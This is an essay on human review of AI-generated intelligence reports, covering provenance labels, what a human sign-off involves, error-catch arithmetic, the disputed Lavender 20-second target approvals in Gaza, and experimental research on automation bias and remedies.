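The argument from urgency doesn't apply to a report that a building is a weapons factory, since the building will still be there next week. It is also weak for reports due in one to seven days, because an hour's review takes up only about 4 percent of even the shortest deadline. If NGA sends such reports without review, it may save staff time, which is a real benefit, but it can't justify the practice by urgency.

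Urgency also doesn't make an error less harmful, because the "launcher" may be a truck with people in it. An agency could send the labeled alert at once, have an analyst open the image immediately afterward, and send a correction if needed. A correction would help recipients who were still deciding what to do, but it would come too late for anyone who had already fired, so the agency would still need to decide which alerts were safe to send before checking.

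### Why "machine" or "human" is not enough

Whitworth's template covers products that no person touched. Many reports fall between those and the ones people write unaided, and a label with only two values describes them badly. Suppose an office sends out 100 reports. Software produced 10 alone, and analysts wrote 60 with AI help and 30 without it. If the 60 are labeled "human", two-thirds of the reports with that label contain AI work that readers don't know about. If the 60 are labeled "machine", a person worked on six out of every seven reports with that label, and readers may learn to ignore the warning.

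The second choice can also make readers distrust good work. Gallegos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi in which people distrusted headlines labeled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or human-made, because they assumed AI had done everything. Inaccurate labels may be worse than none. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that correct source labels helped readers only modestly, while wrong ones obscured differences between kinds of advice that readers could otherwise see.

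NGA's matrix is better than a two-way label because it separates exploitation from dissemination. It still may not distinguish an analyst who searched the whole image from one who accepted the software's boxes. This difference will matter more if agencies adopt the approach panelists described at the USGIF event, in which one analyst might oversee a thousand or more automated processes at once. Over an eight-hour day, that would leave less than 29 seconds for each. Readers would then learn almost nothing from a "human-reviewed" label, even though it would be literally true of every product.

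The notice could instead record which claims a person checked, such as "aircraft count checked against the image; yesterday's count not checked." Software can't reliably work out what was checked from the finished text, so analysts would have to record it as they worked. They would also have a reason to understate the machine's part. *Unspectacular Feed* describes 13 experiments in which Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether or not the disclosure was required.

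## What a human approval has to include to work as a check

When an agency says that a human signed off on a report, it may mean that someone edited the text, verified the claims, authorized the release or accepted responsibility for the result. A person can do any one of these without doing the others.

### Four meanings of "a human signed off"

An analyst can edit a report without checking its facts. Suppose a language model drafts "Eleven fighters are on the north apron, up from four yesterday," and an analyst makes the sentence easier to read by shortening it and moving it to the top of the page. If the analyst hasn't opened the image, any error in the count will remain.

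Verification compares the claims with the evidence. An analyst might open both days' images, count eleven fighters and then four, as the draft says, and leave the draft unchanged. The edit history would show no human contribution, even though only this check could have exposed a wrong count.

An official can correctly judge that a report is safe to send and authorize its release while knowing nothing about the aircraft it describes. The analyst who counted those aircraft may have no authority to send the report to anyone.

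Someone who accepts responsibility for a report agrees to answer for it if it turns out to be wrong. The head of an office could issue a standing order accepting responsibility for everything the software sends overnight, without reading any of the reports before they go out.

An AI draft can reach approval without anyone having looked at the evidence, so somebody has to assign verification as a separate job and leave time for it.

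### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the source material to verify anything in a report. If a model summarizes an intercepted phone call and changes "the shipment may leave Friday" to "the shipment leaves Friday," a reviewer who has only the summary will find it clear and plausible but can't tell that the model removed the uncertainty. If a report based on images says that something is absent, the reviewer also needs the images that the software rejected.

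The reviewer also needs time to examine the evidence. A duty officer with 40 reports to approve in the hour before a morning briefing has 90 seconds for each, and may not open any of the images even with access to all of them. Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies government algorithms, has made the same point about people who oversee automated decisions. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that they are "on a tight schedule."

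Time pressure can do damage that managers don't notice. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that software platforms that reward speed can gradually make deep understanding harder to sustain. He adds that these pressures rarely show up as immediate error. An office could therefore shorten its reviews for months and see only that its reports were going out faster.

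Reviewers also need the expertise to judge the report. One who normally tracks ships might cover a weekend shift and receive a report that a building is a rocket-fuel plant. Even with the images and enough time to study them, this reviewer can't tell a fuel tank from a water tank. Reviewers need to know the software's weaknesses too. One who doesn't know that a detector misses aircraft on snow has no reason to search snow-covered areas more carefully.

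Independence matters because authors tend to see what they meant to find. If an analyst who expects a brigade to move also chooses the sources and writes the AI's instructions, a draft predicting a move will look right to that analyst. A colleague can help, but less so after reading the machine's answer, so a colleague checking an aircraft count could count first and look at the software's number afterward. A second AI model trained on the same kind of pictures may be a poor substitute because it may miss the same aircraft.

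A reviewer must also be able to refuse approval. If a system sends every report after ten minutes unless a senior officer stops it, a junior reviewer who doubts a count in the report can write a comment, but the report will go out before anyone reads the comment. Formal authority to stop a report may not be enough either if the office judges reviewers by how many reports they clear.

An approval also has to include a record of what the reviewer checked. In *Options for Verifying AI-Drafted Defense Acquisition Documents* (Divergent Options, 2026), independent researcher Andreas Ehstand gives an invented example from military purchasing. A contract allows delivery dates to move "only with written approval of the contracting authority," but an AI summary says only that the dates "may be adjusted." A reviewer signs the summary. Months later the schedule slips, and nobody can show that anyone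 examined the condition the summary had left out.

Ehstand suggests recording which version the reviewer saw, which details they checked against which source, what they decided, and who released the document under what authority. If the reviewer checked nothing, the entry would read "observed only." He acknowledges that reviewers might tick "checked" by default, and that a record can't prove that they checked anything or did it well. The record is mainly useful for learning where review finds errors and where it has become routine. Without it, later errors are harder to prevent, but its absence won't let an error through in the current report, as the lack of any of the other five conditions might.

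### How many errors get through

Two numbers determine how much a review achieves. The error rate, *e*, is the share of products that contain a material error before review. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of those errors that the reviewer finds. An office that produces *N* products and corrects or withholds every error it finds sends out *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) wrong products.

Suppose an office produces 1,000 products a day and 3 percent of them, or 30, are wrong. Reviewers spend six minutes on each product and catch 60 percent of the errors. The work takes 100 hours a day, or about 17 people reviewing for six hours each. They stop 18 of the wrong products and approve the other 12.

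At 20 seconds each, one person could review the same 1,000 products in 5.6 hours, within a single shift. The catch rate could hardly stay at 60 percent. If it fell in proportion to review time, it would be about 3 percent, and the reviewer would catch one error a day.

That may be too pessimistic, since some errors are obvious at a glance. But 20 seconds is probably too short to open an image, find the right airfield and count the aircraft, so the reviewer will see only the text. Suppose 6 of the 30 errors are visible there, such as an impossible date or a headline that contradicts the paragraph below it. A reviewer who caught all 6 would still catch only 20 percent of the errors.

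| Review time per product | Hours a day | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0 | 30 |
| 20 seconds, catch rate proportional to time | 5.6 | 3% | 1 | 29 |
| 20 seconds, every error visible in the text caught | 5.6 | 20% | 6 | 24 |
| 6 minutes | 100 | 60% | 18 | 12 |

These figures are invented, and real catch rates also depend on automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output without enough checking. They do show that a quick review can find more errors per hour than a slow one. In the better of the two 20-second cases, the reviewer finds about one error per hour of work, compared with one every five and a half hours in the six-minute review. Quick approval becomes a problem when readers assume the product had the six-minute review, since the signature is the same.

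An office with only 5.6 hours to spare could instead give a full six-minute review to 56 products. If it picked them at random, it would find about one error a day. It could do better if it had a good rule for picking the products most likely to be wrong or to cause harm.

A second reviewer would help if the two made different mistakes. If each caught 60 percent of the errors, together they would let through about 5 of the 30, and the reviews would take 200 hours a day. If the second reviewer missed the same errors as the first, the office would use 100 more hours and still send out 12 errors. Reviewers also stop some correct products. A reviewer who wrongly held back 2 percent of the 970 correct ones would delay 19 good reports a day, slightly more than the 18 errors that reviewer caught.

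An office can't learn its catch rate by counting rejections. Eighteen justified rejections a day could mean that 30 products were wrong and reviewers caught 60 percent of them, missing 12. It could also mean that 90 were wrong and reviewers caught 20 percent, missing 72.

A manager could estimate how many errors reviewers catch by planting known errors in the queue, then removing any they missed before release. If reviewers found 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 60 percent, with a margin of roughly 14 percentage points. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who easily spot a misspelled city may still accept a report that mistakes a decoy for a fighter jet.

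### The case for requiring a signature

Martin set out the idea of intelligence as delegated work in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in September 2026. Decision-makers delegate the work because they can't sit in on another government's deliberations or look at an enemy's missiles themselves. This idea helps explain why a reader might want a person behind a report.

An analyst who then hands part of that work to software is delegating a judgment that the policymaker had already delegated to the intelligence service. The policymaker has no way to question the model and needs somebody in the service who can explain why a claim is in the report. This seems a good argument for having a named person accept responsibility, and also for verification, because people can't explain a claim they have never examined. Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, raised a similar point when she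 asked who was "taking on the risk" once AI had sped up the work, according to GovCIO Media's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*.

Quick approvals also have a practical use, because they can catch software that fails in a way its testers did not anticipate and repeats the error thousands of times. If an update caused a detector to label every truck a missile launcher, even a hurried reviewer would probably notice after seeing ten launchers reported in a supermarket car park. A hurried reviewer is much less likely to notice one wrong count among many correct ones.

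### When a signature protects the system

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight the policies expect. Second, as a result, the policies can make faulty algorithms look legitimate and let agencies and software vendors avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms cause. For instance, an agency might hesitate to buy software that gets 3 percent of reports wrong, but buy it once told that "a human approves every report."

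Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only with approval.

One reply is that a low catch rate in some settings doesn't prove a low rate in all. A trained analyst with an image and six minutes is better placed to catch errors than an official who gets a risk score and can't check it. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency could produce the evidence he asks for by testing reviewers with planted errors. Removing the reviewer also wouldn't make the software more accurate. His objection is strongest against agencies that require a signature but never measure how many errors reviewers catch.

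Green's demand for public approval is harder to meet in intelligence work, where an agency may not want to reveal what its software can detect. Congressional committees or an inspector general could examine the evidence in secret, but that would be weaker than what he wants, because outsiders would have to trust the examiners.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, is concerned with what happens to the person who signs. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyzes several well-known accidents and their media coverage. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator can take the blame and so protect the technology, according to a summary of her work by EPIC, an organization for ethnographers in industry. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant,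 the pilots of a crashed Air France jet and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car.

The reviewer with 20 seconds per report is in much the same position. Suppose a truck is misidentified as a missile launcher in one of the day's 1,000 reports, and a commander bombs the truck. Investigators will find the reviewer's name on the report, but they may not find the name of the manager who set the pace or the engineer who chose the detector's threshold.

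Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) reports that software controls a modern airliner for most of a flight, yet US regulations hold the pilots responsible throughout, and courts have upheld this. The article treats this as a case of the crumple zone, but a defender of the rule could point out that airlines train their pilots, give them instruments and let them take over from the autopilot. People often accept responsibility for things they only partly control, as a surgeon does for an operation that depends on a whole team.

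The comparison works only for a reviewer who has the image, enough time and the power to refuse. When a reviewer lacks these, an agency that wants to hold somebody responsible should look to whoever decided on the 20-second review. A record like the one described in Divergent Options could help investigators see what the reviewer had to work with, but it could also make things worse for a reviewer who ticked "checked" a thousand times because they had no other choice in the job.

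### The allegation of 20-second approvals in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *‘Lavender’* that intelligence officers had approved people as bombing targets in about 20 seconds each. His sources were six unnamed Israeli officers who said they had worked with AI targeting during the war in Gaza. They said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind its choices. Approval to bomb someone is graver than approval to send a report, but in both cases a person has to decide whether a machine's output is correct.

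One officer said he spent the 20 seconds making sure the target was male. He felt he had "zero added value as a human" beyond giving a stamp of approval, as quoted in Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024). Checks on the machine's output were apparently more careful at first, but were later reduced to whether the target was a man, according to an officer identified as "B." and quoted by Common Dreams.

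If this account is accurate, the check could catch a woman the system had listed by mistake, but not a man with no connection to an armed group, however carefully the officer performed it. The officers said they knew that about 10 percent of the system's results were wrong, which would be around 3,700 of the 37,000 people if the rate held for the whole list.

Ynet reported that the 10 percent figure came from a random sample, after which the army approved wide use of the system. Such a sample can measure the error rate, but not how many errors the officers caught afterward. An officer also described constant pressure to supply more targets, which would have made it harder to reject any of them.

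The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the central claims in a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF said that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives, and that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also said its directives required analysts to conduct "independent examinations" and verify that each target met the legal definitions.

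The army's and the officers' accounts contradict each other about what the software did. They conflict less about the review, because the army described what its directives required and the officers described what they did. An army can require an independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on it. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) also found the accounts partly compatible, and asked whether anyone had properly vetted the targets after the software produced them.

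The dispute returned in September 2026 with the Israeli-made documentary *NAZA*. The film used conversations with 24 military or intelligence sources whose identities the filmmakers protected, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026). The IDF "categorically" rejected the allegations and said nobody could verify who the speakers were or whether they had served. In a longer rebuttal on October 1, it again denied letting AI select targets and said the film relied on uncorroborated testimony from junior personnel, according to Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (2026).

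In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, the Israeli writer Sebastian Ben Daniel (2026) has since used the case to make an argument close to Green's. He contends that individual approvals made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. When officers approve targets in seconds, he writes, the fact that a human signed off "tells us remarkably little" about who is being killed or why. His essay is an opinion piece and takes the disputed testimony as true, but his point about signatures would hold for any process that fast.

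A slower review would have required slower bombing or many more analysts. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At one hour each, which still seems short for deciding whether someone belongs to an armed group, it would take 100 analysts about two months of six-hour days. The Conversation reported that an Israeli intelligence officer said in 2023 that having a human review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all."

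*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, suggests that automation bias, pressure for large numbers of targets and fatigue could together explain such hurried reviews. It also cautions that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the system. Logs showing which files each officer opened, and for how long, would be better evidence than the testimony or the directives.

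## Automation bias in people who review machine output

Reviewers may accept a machine's wrong answer even when they have the image, enough time and the power to refuse. This tendency, called automation bias, reduces the share of errors they catch, and any human approval depends on catching errors. Most of the evidence comes from people flying simulated aircraft or reading medical scans.

### Two ways to be wrong with a machine's help

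An analyst makes a commission error by accepting the software's "fighter" label on a fuel truck, and an omission error by overlooking a fighter because the software missed it. Checking the boxes the software drew can expose only commission errors, because there is no box around a fighter it missed.

Automation bias differs from confirmation bias, which is the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes. An analyst who expects a brigade to move may read parked trucks as preparation, with or without software. Automation bias can lead analysts to abandon their own view, as when someone correctly counts ten fighters, sees that the software counted eleven, and changes the answer. The two biases can combine when a machine's finding matches what the analyst expected.

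### Why people defer

One cause is limited attention. Parasuraman and Manzey, who reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military, attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). People are most likely to skip an independent check when they have a lot on their minds. A duty officer with 40 reports to approve will look hardest at the ones that seem odd, so a neat machine-made aircraft count will get less scrutiny.

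People also learn to trust a machine that is usually right. If 3 percent of an office's products are wrong, a new reviewer has a 54 percent chance of getting 20 correct ones in a row at the start, and checking them will have seemed like wasted effort. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Relying on a good tool is usually reasonable, but it becomes a bias when the reviewer doesn't use available evidence against the tool.

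A machine's answer can also act as an anchor, pulling later estimates toward it. An analyst who has read "eleven" may stop counting at eleven, or decide that a doubtful shape must be the eleventh. Language models may strengthen this effect because their text sounds so confident. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, calls this plausible but notes that the studies it covered had not tested it directly.

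People do less when they think someone or something else is responsible. In an office, the analyst may rely on the software, the supervisor on the analyst, and the releasing official on both.

### Students with a fallible autopilot

The best-known early experiment is reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the map or a gauge required a response.

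Half of the students had an automated aid that announced what needed doing. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted those instructions. Almost a quarter followed all six. Students who felt that the aid let them hand off responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

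Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events compared with 84 for the others. The benefit of the aid when it was right outweighed the extra errors students made when it was wrong. An agency that measured only average accuracy would conclude that the people and the machine worked well together, and might not notice how rarely the people caught the machine's mistakes.

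### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion

Radiologists resemble imagery analysts more closely than students do, because they have trained for years to find small things in pictures. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast scans on a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a rating supposedly made by a new AI system. The first 10 of these ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

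*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. The table shows how experience affected the results of both experiments.

| Readers | Breast scans rated correctly, AI right | Breast scans rated correctly, AI wrong | Brain scans judged clear, no AI | Same brain scans judged clear, false AI finding |
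|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped a great deal in both experiments, but even very experienced readers of breast scans got more than half wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The breast-scan figures probably overstate the problem in daily work, because the AI was simulated and its early run of correct answers was designed to win trust. The scans with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read, which can't be ruled out because nobody read them unaided. The brain-scan experiment did include unaided reading, but each of its percentages is based on only 30 readings.

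These were mainly tests of commission errors. In another breast-scan study, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers also gave those scans less visual attention. Many probably missed the cancer because they didn't look at it for long enough, not because they noticed it and dismissed it.

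A machine's suggestion can also make people more confident without making them re-examine the evidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed their rating after seeing an AI's output gave a mix of reasons, including that the output had shown them something they had missed. Those who changed only their confidence mostly did so because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. In an intelligence report, a similar increase in confidence could change "likely" to "very likely" without any new evidence.

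### Language-model advice to doctors

A doctor who reads a case history and a chatbot's diagnosis is doing something similar to an analyst reviewing an AI draft. In a trial in Pakistan in summer 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT-4o that they were free to ignore. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases.

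*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Even so, those given advice with errors in three cases scored 73.3 percent for their reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the others. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If all of it came from those three cases, scores on them fell by about 28 points. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result doesn't depend on how good the model was. A better model would make such errors less often, but doctors might be no better at catching them.

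Pathologists were less easily influenced. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they estimated a percentage for each tissue sample and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25 percent threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and showed automation bias in the other 38, about 7 percent of all assessments, by abandoning a correct answer. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

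Some researchers think experiments exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias tested experts on work that matched their jobs. Where other studies did find the bias under those conditions, it was much weaker. The radiology and physician trials show that expertise doesn't fully prevent the bias, but an agency shouldn't assume that its analysts would do as badly as the online workers.

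### Soldiers, aircraft and the missing analysts

Published experiments on working intelligence or imagery analysts are hard to find, although agencies may have run their own in secret. The closest substitutes are two studies in which people identified aircraft.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation attributed to an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer.

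People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the overconfidence of beginners. If they are right, a short introduction to AI might make a reviewer more deferential, but the study didn't test this because it only compared people by the background they already had. The percentages also include changes that followed good advice.

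Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to verify the answer, about 8 percent of cadets and 18 percent of the public were swayed by wrong AI advice, after adjustment for differences such as knowledge of AI.

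Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the gap, but part of it may simply be that cadets changed their answers less often whatever the advice. Cadets did take testing into account, switching in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. This is mildly encouraging for agencies that tell reviewers how well a model performed in tests.

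Kahn and colleagues call the study of cadets the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, although the cadets had no analytic experience and nothing at stake, and the study could not measure omission errors.

Research on radiologists and airport screeners can fill part of the gap by showing how trained people behave when they search large numbers of images for something rare, often in a hurry. Airport screeners, like imagery analysts, also face people who try to hide things. But a screener can have a suspicious bag opened, and a radiologist may learn from a later test whether a shadow was cancer. An imagery analyst may wait years to learn whether a building was a weapons factory, or never learn. Analysts also compare images with intercepts and older reports, which gives them more chances to notice a contradiction. The medical and airport studies are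 therefore a better guide to how analysts check an aircraft count than to how they judge an enemy's intentions.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss rare things more often than common ones. In the original experiment, searchers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Airport screeners and radiologists show the same pattern. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that searchers look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer.

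*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "nothing there," but they were not noticeably worse at telling a target from its surroundings. The effect was about as strong in professionals as in novices. Small studies reported the largest effects, so the published average may be too high.

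Triage should reduce this problem for an analyst looking for missile launchers. In the earlier made-up search, one tile in 2,000 contained a launcher, but one alert in twelve did, so an analyst working through the alerts would see launchers fairly often. Triage would not help the analyst find launchers that triggered no alert.

As software improves, its mistakes become rarer, and reviewers become more likely to miss each one. If reviewers behaved like the searchers in the original experiment, they would miss 7 percent of the wrong products, or 35, when 500 in 1,000 were wrong, and 30 percent, or 3, when 10 in 1,000 were wrong. Readers would be much better off with the improved software, but each remaining error would be about four times as likely to get past the reviewer. An office therefore shouldn't assume that a catch rate it measured when the software was poor still holds after an upgrade.

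Laboratory studies may overstate how strong the effect is in intelligence work, where analysts rarely learn quickly whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found the effect stronger when people were told after every image whether they had been right, since people who are repeatedly told "correct, nothing there" learn to expect nothing.

### When people reject good advice

People also distrust machines that are right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Military crews have made both mistakes. In 2003, accidents involving the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles killed three people, partly because crews' established practice favored the automated settings. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian,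 but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is probably too high. It is based on nearly the same number of trials as the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to reject.

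A 2024 trial of 50 American-style generalists and emergency physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, provides clearer evidence. Doctors with access to a language model scored only slightly higher on written cases than those without it (76 percent versus 74 percent), even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

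The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from unlike tasks could be compared. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

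When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed either alone, with an effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone, with an effect size of 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment.

In one experiment, people and an AI working together identified birds better than either did alone. People scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the two together scored 69 percent, which was better than people alone (55 percent) but worse than the AI alone (73 percent).

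Some arithmetic shows how a reviewer can make a good system worse. Let *f* be the share of correct products that a reviewer changes into wrong ones. With the error rate *e* and the catch rate *c*, and assuming that the reviewer properly corrects every error found, review reduces the number of wrong products only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose that 50 products in 1,000 are wrong and the reviewer corrects 40 percent of them, or 20. If the reviewer also introduces errors into 3 percent of the 950 correct products, about 29, the office will send out about 59 wrong products instead of 50. Review would reduce the number of wrong products only if the reviewer introduced errors into fewer than about 2.1 percent of the correct ones. If better software cut the initial error rate to 1 percent and the reviewer still corrected 40 percent of the wrong products, that limit would fall to about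 0.4 percent.

This is a serious objection to requiring human approval for tasks that software does better than people, such as some routine counts. It is much weaker if the reviewer can't overwrite the machine's answer alone. An office could send each disagreement and the image to a second analyst, so that a reviewer's mistake would cause a delay instead of an error in the report. Very few of the experiments tried anything like this. In more than 95 percent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

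Their results were also better for creating content than for choosing between options. The combination beat the better partner by 0.19 on creative tasks, although that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and fell short by 0.27 on decisions. Writing a report with a language model is closer to a creative task, while judging whether the draft is correct is a decision. An office might therefore get help with drafting and still be poor at reviewing.

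### Which remedies have worked in tests

Earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people are less likely to over-rely on an AI when they decide before seeing its recommendation. But some of the cadets, members of the public and pathologists studied still abandoned correct answers even though they had judged first. This step takes time, so an office could limit it to the most important claim in each report, such as the aircraft count.

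Planting known errors in the review queue can show what share of errors reviewers catch, and it may also help them catch more. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10 percent of 250 images. Adding 50 images that all contained a T, and showing the students where it was after each answer, helped them find more of the Ts in the ordinary images without more false alarms. The added images apparently worked by making Ts seem more common.

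Airports use software that adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes doing something similar with AI assistance by secretly adding mistakes to what a user receives.

Planting errors might do little to help a reviewer spot a dropped "possibly," because in Becker's experiments it mainly helped people find targets that closely resembled the planted ones. It could also take a lot of work. The extra images in the experiment raised the share containing a T from 10 to 25 percent. To reach 25 percent, an office with 30 wrong products in 1,000 would have to plant about 293 more, which would add 29 hours of six-minute reviews a day. Planting fewer might also help, but the experiment didn't establish how few would be enough.

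Other results are less favorable. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not detect more cancers than having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in an older set of experiments on rare targets, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, out of seven remedies tried, and that they also increased false alarms.

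Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither an AI's explanations nor its confidence scores made a significant difference on average, although many developers hope these will help people decide when to trust it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, warns that explanations can even increase trust in wrong answers. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations do reduce over-reliance when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out from scratch. A link that opens the image at the disputed aircraft, or the intercept at the quoted sentence, should therefore help more than a paragraph of reasoning.

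In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light-style rating for each piece of advice, averaged from three other language models.

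Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The gain is about half the loss in the 2025 trial, though the two trials used different models. The result can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the ratings, but it fits the earlier suggestion that specific warnings help more than general ones. The ratings would help less if the other models made the same mistakes, and a false green light could make matters worse.

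**Training and reminders.** In a second experiment, Skitka tested several simple remedies on 144 students flying alone or in pairs. Students who received ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the aid's six wrong directives. Those who had learned about automation bias, including both kinds of error and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. The training did not reduce omission errors. Telling students that they must verify every directive had no significant effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each one.

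Adding a second crew member didn't help either. The co-pilots had to solve arithmetic problems as well as watch instruments, much as a supervisor has other work to do. An agency that only adds a second signature, or a checkbox reminding analysts to verify, has little reason to expect fewer errors. Teaching people about the bias seems worthwhile for catching wrong claims, but doctors in Pakistan were still misled after 20 hours of AI training.

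Requiring reviewers to sign a report is supposed to make them careful because they will have to answer for mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested the effect of accountability on professional pilots in a flight simulator. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had tried to make them feel that way. Careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so the result doesn't show that an agency can create the feeling by requiring a signature.

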